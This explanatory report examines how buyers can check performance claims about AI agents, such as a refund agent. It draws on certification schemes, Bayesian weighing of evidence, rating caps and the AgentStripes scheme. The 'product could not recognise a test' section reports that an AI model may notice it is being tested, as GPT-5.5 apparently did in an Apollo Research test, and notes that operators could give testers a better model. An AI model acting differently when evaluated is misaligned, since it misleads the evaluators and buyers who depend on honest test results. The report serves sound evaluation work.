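On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended its plan to make outside certification mandatory, four months before it was due to take effect. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The security standard still applies, but for now the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. According to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, contracting officers have instructions to remove the outside assessment requirement from existing tenders and contracts.

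A task force is reviewing the programme. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the suspension. Most respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), a former chief information officer of the department argued against loosening the standard. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside certification remained suspended.

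About 2,000 contractors had already obtained certificates voluntarily or at a customer's request. The Cyber AB cites these certificates as a sign that security is improving. Each certificate shows that a company met the standard on the day of its assessment, which is more than a self-reported score shows. A fall in successful attacks would be better evidence that the programme had worked.

### The case for letting suppliers declare their own results

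Most goods reach the market without certification by an outside body. The maker tests the product and signs a supplier's declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the rules. In the United States, a company can declare that a computer monitor meets the limits on radio interference, but a mobile phone, which is designed to transmit, needs certification. European manufacturers can put the CE mark on many electrical goods based on their own declaration.

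The argument for this approach is that certification charges every honest supplier to stop a few dishonest or careless ones. If the 60 products in the 2009 ENERGY STAR tests were typical, certifying 10,000 products would catch about 170 that failed the standard, while the makers of the other 9,830 would pay for a check they did not need. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.3% to 9%, so the number caught could be anywhere from about 30 to 900. Catching even 900 slightly wasteful refrigerators might not justify the expense, though catching that many faulty heart monitors easily would.

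The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that speaks for small firms, estimates that complying with CMMC can cost such a firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, because the firm still has to buy secure systems and document them. Removing the assessor saves the firm about $205,000, but the department loses its best protection against scores like MORSECORP's.

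Delay may be the stronger objection to outside certification. GovDataHosting estimates that about 80,000 companies need the level of security that phase 2 would have had outsiders certify, and The Cyber AB counts just over 110 authorised assessment firms. These firms issued about 2,000 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 105 a month. At that pace, certifying the remaining companies would have taken about 60 years. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, but to finish by then, assessors would have had to issue certificates about 26 times as fast on average. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

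PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, proposes an option between a bare self-assessment and a full certificate. Small firms would upload evidence for each requirement, and a named executive would sign for each one. Software would review the evidence, and assessors would check a sample of companies. An executive who must sign personally has a reason to ask the IT staff for bad news, which addresses the problem that The Cyber AB found in its own organisation. PreVeil also suggests using one assessor instead of three for small firms, which it says would cut the cost of an assessment by about two-thirds.

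A self-declaration also needs a penalty behind it. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The law firm Jenner & Block points out in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that contractors' risk of liability may have grown since the suspension, because the department now relies mainly on what they report.

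### When self-reports held up, and whether AI services qualify

#### Outsiders could measure the product on sale

The figures manufacturers reported to ENERGY STAR seem to have been mostly accurate, even though the EPA seldom checked them. One likely reason is that anyone could buy a refrigerator and measure it. Rival manufacturers did so, and their complaints led to a dispute between the Department of Energy and LG over how to test some of LG's models.

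A rival or a rater can buy access to the refund agent as easily as they can buy a refrigerator, unless the operator's contract forbids publishing test results. But the operator may update its agent every month, whereas a refrigerator stays the same after it leaves the factory. Outsiders can therefore check claims about an AI service only if the operator keeps old versions available long enough to retest.

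#### Everyone used the same procedure

The EPA could tell Kia that a figure was wrong by six miles per gallon because the law specified how to measure fuel economy. Refund agents have no official test, so an operator whose claim of 95% correct decisions is disputed can reply that it counted decisions differently, and it may be right. Most AI services currently lack such a test, though this is the easiest condition to fix. An association of shops could publish a definition of a correct decision and a rule for sampling requests, and operators could use both to test themselves.

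#### The product could not recognise a test

Volkswagen's case is the closest to AI, but the problem is worse with AI. A car needed special software to detect a test, whereas an AI model may notice one without being programmed to, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to do in Apollo Research's test. An operator could also identify a testing laboratory's account and give it a better model than customers get.

The remedy that worked for cars was to measure them in ordinary use. The shop can do the same by having staff re-decide a random sample of real requests after the agent has handled them, so that neither the agent nor the operator can know in advance which decisions staff will check.

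#### The figures came from records kept for another purpose

Payroll records made nursing homes' staffing figures more reliable because homes already needed those records to pay people. Homes' reports of falls were not tied to records kept for another purpose, and more than two-fifths of serious falls were missing from them.

The refund operator's claims divide similarly. Payment records can confirm how many refunds the agent issued, how much it paid and how quickly, and the shop's bank has its own copy, so the shop can accept the operator's figures for these with little risk. But payment records don't show whether a customer deserved the money, so the claim of 95% accuracy is more like a nursing home's count of its own falls.

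#### Exaggeration was likely to cost more than it gained

At the EPA's testing rate, each of the 40,000 models on the ENERGY STAR list in 2009 had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being tested in a given year. If nothing else restrained a manufacturer, the penalty for a false label needed to be more than about 1,300 times the yearly gain to deter cheating. Carmakers faced far more frequent tests and far larger penalties, but Volkswagen could discount both because its software made detection unlikely.

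For AI services, the chance of detection is low and the penalties are uneven. The FTC has acted against a handful of companies, and the False Claims Act helps only when the government is the buyer. A start-up with few assets may also have less to lose than Volkswagen did. A shop can set a stronger penalty in its contract. Suppose the operator would gain $5,000 a year by claiming 95% when the true figure is 90%, and the shop's yearly check has a 50% chance of exposing the difference. A clause that makes the operator pay back more than $10,000 if it fails the check would remove the expected profit from exaggerating, as long as the operator is still in business and able to pay.

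#### Buyers could live with an error until somebody found it

The maker of a mislabelled refrigerator can later compensate the owner for slightly higher electricity bills, and Hyundai and Kia could repay drivers for extra fuel. But Volkswagen's cars had been polluting for about six years when the company confessed, and no settlement could undo the effect on people who had breathed the air.

Most of the refund agent's mistakes can be put right with money, so a shop could reasonably start with the operator's own figure, a sample of rechecked decisions and a contract that penalises exaggeration. A hospital choosing a sepsis model can't wait for later checks, because a patient whom the model misses may die before anybody checks the seller's claims. It needs an independent test on its own patients before it relies on the alerts.

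## How should the evidence be combined into one judgement?

The shop now has to decide whether to buy the refund agent. Its evidence is the operator's claim of 95%, a laboratory result of 180 correct decisions out of 200, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a record of very few upheld disputes. MLCommons (2025) asked a group of experts which evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

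### Preparing the evidence

A buyer or a rating body can work through the file in six steps:

1. Restate the claim so that somebody could check it, and split it if it contains several promises. "Decides 95% of requests correctly" and "never pays more than $500 without approval" need separate evidence.
2. List every item of evidence, including unfavourable results and anything the operator declined to provide.
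3. Set aside items about another version of the agent or another task.
4. Group the items that come from the same source, and count each group once.
5. Work out how far each group should change the buyer's mind.
6. Give one mark for performance and another for the strength of the evidence.

Splitting the claim matters because good results on one promise can distract from a gap in another. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and uses an invented refund agent to show how a buyer who looks only at task success can overlook a weak safeguard.

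Separate marks stop a well-tested mediocre agent from looking the same as an untested agent with an impressive claim. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, already keep the two apart, as Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentStripes*. A rater of refund agents could use four evidence grades:

| Evidence grade | Minimum evidence about the current version |
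|---|---|
| A | An independent test, and a random sample of everyday decisions that someone other than the operator has rechecked |
| B | An independent test |
| C | The operator's own test, with records that outsiders can inspect |
| D | The operator's figure alone |

The refund agent would get a performance mark of "about 90%, range 85% to 93%" and an evidence grade of B.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

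The shop can work out how much each item should count by comparing two possible figures for the agent's true accuracy, the advertised 95% and a lower figure of 88%. It starts by treating them as equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

In a hypothetical group of 200 operators, 100 have agents that are right 95% of the time and 100 have agents that are right 88% of the time. Almost all of the more accurate operators would advertise 95%. If 80 of the others would too, about 180 operators make the claim, and about 100 of them are telling the truth. The claim therefore moves the odds from even to about 1.25 to 1 in favour of 95%.

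Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, turns this count into a formula:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if 95% is true ÷ probability of the evidence if 88% is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under both figures has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Kaur (2026) applies this to safety testing in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models doesn't help us tell them apart, however high its success rate.

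The laboratory's result is much stronger evidence than the claim. An agent with 95% accuracy would score exactly 180 out of 200 in about 0.15% of tests, and an agent with 88% accuracy would do so in about 6.3%. The result therefore favours 88% by about 42 to 1. The claim favours 95% by 1.25 to 1, so together they favour 88% by about 33 to 1, which gives a 97% chance that 88% is the right one of the two figures.

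The table adds the certificate and the low dispute count. The probabilities assigned to them are guesses, but reasonable ones, because careless operators can also get certificates and discourage complaints.

| Evidence | Probability if accuracy is 95% | Probability if accuracy is 88% | Likelihood ratio | Chance of 88% so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 50% |
| Operator claims 95% | Nearly 100% | 80% | 1.25 to 1 for 95% | 44% |
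| 180 correct out of 200 | 0.15% | 6.3% | 42 to 1 for 88% | 97% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 60% | 50% | 1.2 to 1 for 95% | 97% |
| Few upheld disputes | 75% | 60% | 1.25 to 1 for 95% | 96% |

Together, the certificate and the disputes lower the chance of 88% by between one and two percentage points.

#### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Using only the claim and the test, the shop can change one assumption at a time:

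| Changed assumption | Chance of the lower figure |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Only one in five of the less accurate operators would claim 95% | 89% |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the laboratory tested another version | 86% |
| The lower figure is 85% instead of 88% | 85% |
| The shop was 90% sure of the 95% figure just before the test, having already taken the operator's claim into account | 82% |
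| Reviewers wrongly marked four correct decisions as errors | 43% |

The third row assumes that the other version was equally likely to have either accuracy. A modest doubt about the version cuts the test's likelihood ratio from 42 to about 7, so the shop should resolve that doubt first.

Scoring mistakes matter even more. Each time a reviewer rescores an error as a correct decision, the odds in favour of 88% fall by a factor of about 2.6.

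Comparing only two figures can also mislead. If the shop had compared 95% with 80%, the same test would have favoured 95% by about 25 to 1, because an agent with 80% accuracy is even less likely to score 90% than one with 95% accuracy. The shop can avoid this by considering every possible accuracy. If it treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, a score of 180 out of 200 gives an average estimate of just under 90% and only about a 0.1% chance that the true figure is 95% or higher.

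*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers also used likelihood ratios to weigh evidence when they assessed a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. They left exact values out of their main findings because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A rater of refund agents has an easier task, since it can use probability theory to calculate the ratio for a test with countable errors. For the certificate and the disputes, the rater should publish a range or write "weak".

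#### Items that share a source

The shop can multiply likelihood ratios only if the items of evidence are independent once the true accuracy is fixed. Otherwise, it may count shared information more than once, as *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) warns. If the operator's 95% appears in a brochure, on an agent card and in a trade magazine, the shop still has one claim. If it treated each copy as new evidence worth 1.25 to 1, 17 copies would be enough to outweigh the laboratory test.

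In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) measured a similar effect on model rankings. They collected published scores on 148 benchmarks for 354 model configurations, then listed some of the benchmarks several times without adding any new results. With equal weights, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. When they gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63, but this hardly changed how well the rankings predicted results on other benchmarks.

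Agreement alone doesn't prove that two items share a source. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* notes that the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website are highly correlated but may still measure different things. Similarly, if two laboratories draw separate samples of requests and both find a 90% success rate, they probably agree because the agent is right about 90% of the time, and the shop should count both tests in full.

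### Averages, minimum requirements and caps

A public rating needs a simpler rule than Bayes' rule, and many raters use a weighted average. Its weakness is that a high mark in one area makes up for a low mark in another, as the European Commission handbook explains. In the example below, three refund agents get marks out of 100, all four areas count equally, and the pass mark is 70.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
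|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 (failed an independent test) | 85 (passed an independent test) | 90 (operator's own figure) |
| Certificates | 95 | 50 | 90 |
| Documentation | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Disputes | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 74 | 66 | 88 |
| Average of at least 70 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Accuracy of at least 60 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Total capped at 50 without an independent test | 74 | 66 | 50 |

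Averaging the four marks would approve agent A, which failed its test, and reject agent B, which passed. A geometric mean (the fourth root of the four marks multiplied together) penalises a very low mark more heavily, but it puts B only just ahead of A, at 65 to 63.

A rater needs both a minimum requirement for accuracy and a cap on ratings that rest on weak evidence. The minimum alone would stop A but let C pass on an unchecked figure. The cap alone would limit C's rating but not A's, because the evidence against A is strong.

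The *AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026), from the training organisation SANS Institute, caps companies' AI security grades in two ways. A capability that a company reports without documents can score at most 2 out of 5, and the overall grade can't be more than one stage above the company's weakest area. Requiring documents is a weak test, since an operator can document a control it never uses.

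### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes*, published in October 2026, combines all three approaches. It rates one released version of an AI agent on 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long the agent can run and getting approval before consequential actions. It assesses how carefully developers have built the agent but doesn't measure how often the agent does its job correctly.

Each capability gets a rating *r* from 0 to 3 and an evidence credit *e*. The credit is 0.5 if the evidence is only documentation, 0.7 for code, 0.85 for the developer's own test runs, 0.95 for tests that anyone can repeat, and 1 for tests by the assessor or an independent party. The capability then earns

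(*r*/3) × *e*

A weighted average of these results gives a score out of 100, and the agent gets one stripe for every 12.5 points, up to seven. Minimum requirements can keep it below the level its score indicates. For example, an agent can't get more than two stripes until someone has shown its main safety behaviours in actual runs.

Multiplying the rating by the credit can produce odd results. A strong safeguard known only from documentation scores 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate one that an assessor can see in the code. So Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

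The researchers applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Three language-model judges rated each capability, and software checked that the passages the judges quoted existed. Seventeen agents got one stripe, and one got two. The researchers gave the other 12 a range because the judges had not seen the files needed to determine a single level.

A second panel that judged the same files assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. In another comparison, where the files also changed, the levels matched for only 11 of 22 agents, no better than chance. A rater should therefore decide in advance which files every judge will see. Even the first result shows only that the judges were consistent, because they all came from one model family and nobody compared them with human judges.

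The minimum requirements decided most of the levels. Randomly varying the weights, credits and similar settings changed the final level of at most one agent, but loosening the safety requirement by one point changed the levels of 13. The researchers set these requirements by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results. Nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes fail less often, and the researchers advise against using the levels for public rankings or to approve an agent for use.

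### When evidence expires

An AgentStripes result applies to a single release and lapses when the next release comes out. Ratings based on test runs also lapse if the model behind the agent changes, and any result more than a year old needs a new assessment. These rules are simple and strict, but an operator that releases a new version every week would almost never have a valid rating.

Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence should carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

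| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces the model | Accuracy test; test for invented policy clauses | Test showing that the payment server blocks refunds over $500 |
| The operator changes the harness so that the agent can issue refunds by a new route | Accuracy test; test of the payment limit | Audit of the complaints procedure |
| The shop rewrites its returns policy | Accuracy test, because the reviewers applied the old policy | Test of the payment limit |

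The payment limit still holds after a change of model only if the server enforces it regardless of what the model writes. If the limit is just an instruction in the agent's prompt, a new model may not follow it. The operator also has an incentive to list as few dependencies as possible, so someone else should review the list. Nobody has yet tested whether Srivastava's method leads to better decisions.

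After a model change, the shop can keep the old accuracy figure as history and order a smaller test. If the new version gets 95 out of 100 requests right, that result is about 18 times as likely if its true accuracy is 95% as it would be at 88%. If it gets 88 right, that result is about 43 times as likely at 88% accuracy as at 95%.

### Operators without a record

A new operator has no disputes or past tests, but its agent may be excellent. The rater should record the evidence as missing and leave the performance mark open. The rater should treat an operator differently if it refuses a test it could easily take.

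CMS, the agency that runs the US nursing-home ratings, makes a similar distinction. Under its 2023 rules, a home that submitted no staffing data by the deadline got one star for staffing. A home with valid staffing levels but no turnover figures, perhaps because it had too few nurses to calculate them, kept a rating based on its other measures. CMS scaled the points from those measures up to the full 380, so a home with 200 of the 250 available points ended up with 304 and four stars. This assumes the home would have done equally well on the missing measures, which is a safer assumption when the home couldn't choose which ones to leave out.

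A rater should treat a new operator's early results with caution, because ten correct decisions out of ten don't show that an agent is always right. If similar agents are usually right about 90% of the time, the rater can start the new one with 20 imaginary decisions, 18 of them correct. Ten real successes then raise the estimate to 28 out of 30, or 93%. After 190 correct decisions out of 200, the estimate is 94.5%, and the imaginary decisions barely lower it from the observed 95%. The rater should also confirm that the operator really is new, since one with a bad record could return under another name.

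Testing in stages also lowers the initial cost, because nobody pays for security tests on an agent that can't do the work. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence in which an agent must first show that it can do a task, then that it keeps to that task, and only later that it resists attacks. The ladder, a prototype from MLCommons, rates an agent separately on each task. A shop could similarly limit a new agent to refunds below $20 until the shop has rechecked a few hundred of the agent's decisions.

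### How much checking is worth paying for

A test is worth buying only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refund requests a year, an AI agent would save it $30,000 in staff costs after paying for the agent, and each wrong decision costs $40. At 95% accuracy, the agent makes 500 errors costing $20,000, so the shop gains $10,000 a year. At 88%, it makes 1,200 errors costing $48,000, so the shop loses $18,000.

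If there is a 50% chance that the agent's accuracy is 95%, buying it without a test would lose the shop an average of $4,000 a year, so the shop should decline. With a perfect test, the shop would buy the agent only if its accuracy was 95%, for an average gain of $5,000.

If the shop tests an agent on 200 requests and buys it when at least 185 decisions are correct, it will accept about 96% of the good agents and 3% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about $4,500 over the first year. That makes the test worth buying at $3,000. A much larger test could add at most about $500 to the gain.

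The value of the test grows with the number of requests. The same test is worth about $45,000 to a shop with 100,000 requests a year, but only about $450 to a shop with 1,000. The smaller shop should recheck some decisions itself or share the cost of the test with other shops.

Once the laboratory has reported 180 correct decisions, the chance that the agent is as good as claimed is about 3%. Setting aside any doubts about the scoring, even a perfect second test would then be worth less than $300 to the shop with 10,000 requests. The shop would do better to reject the agent or ask for a price cut of more than $18,000 a year.

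A test of a few hundred requests provides little evidence about rare and expensive errors. Kaur calculates that if the true rate of harmful results is either one in 1,000 trials or one in 2,000, a test of 520 trials with no harm favours the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1. The shop would be better protected against a $5,000 refund to the wrong person if the payment server blocked large refunds until a person approved them, and if the shop tested that the block works.
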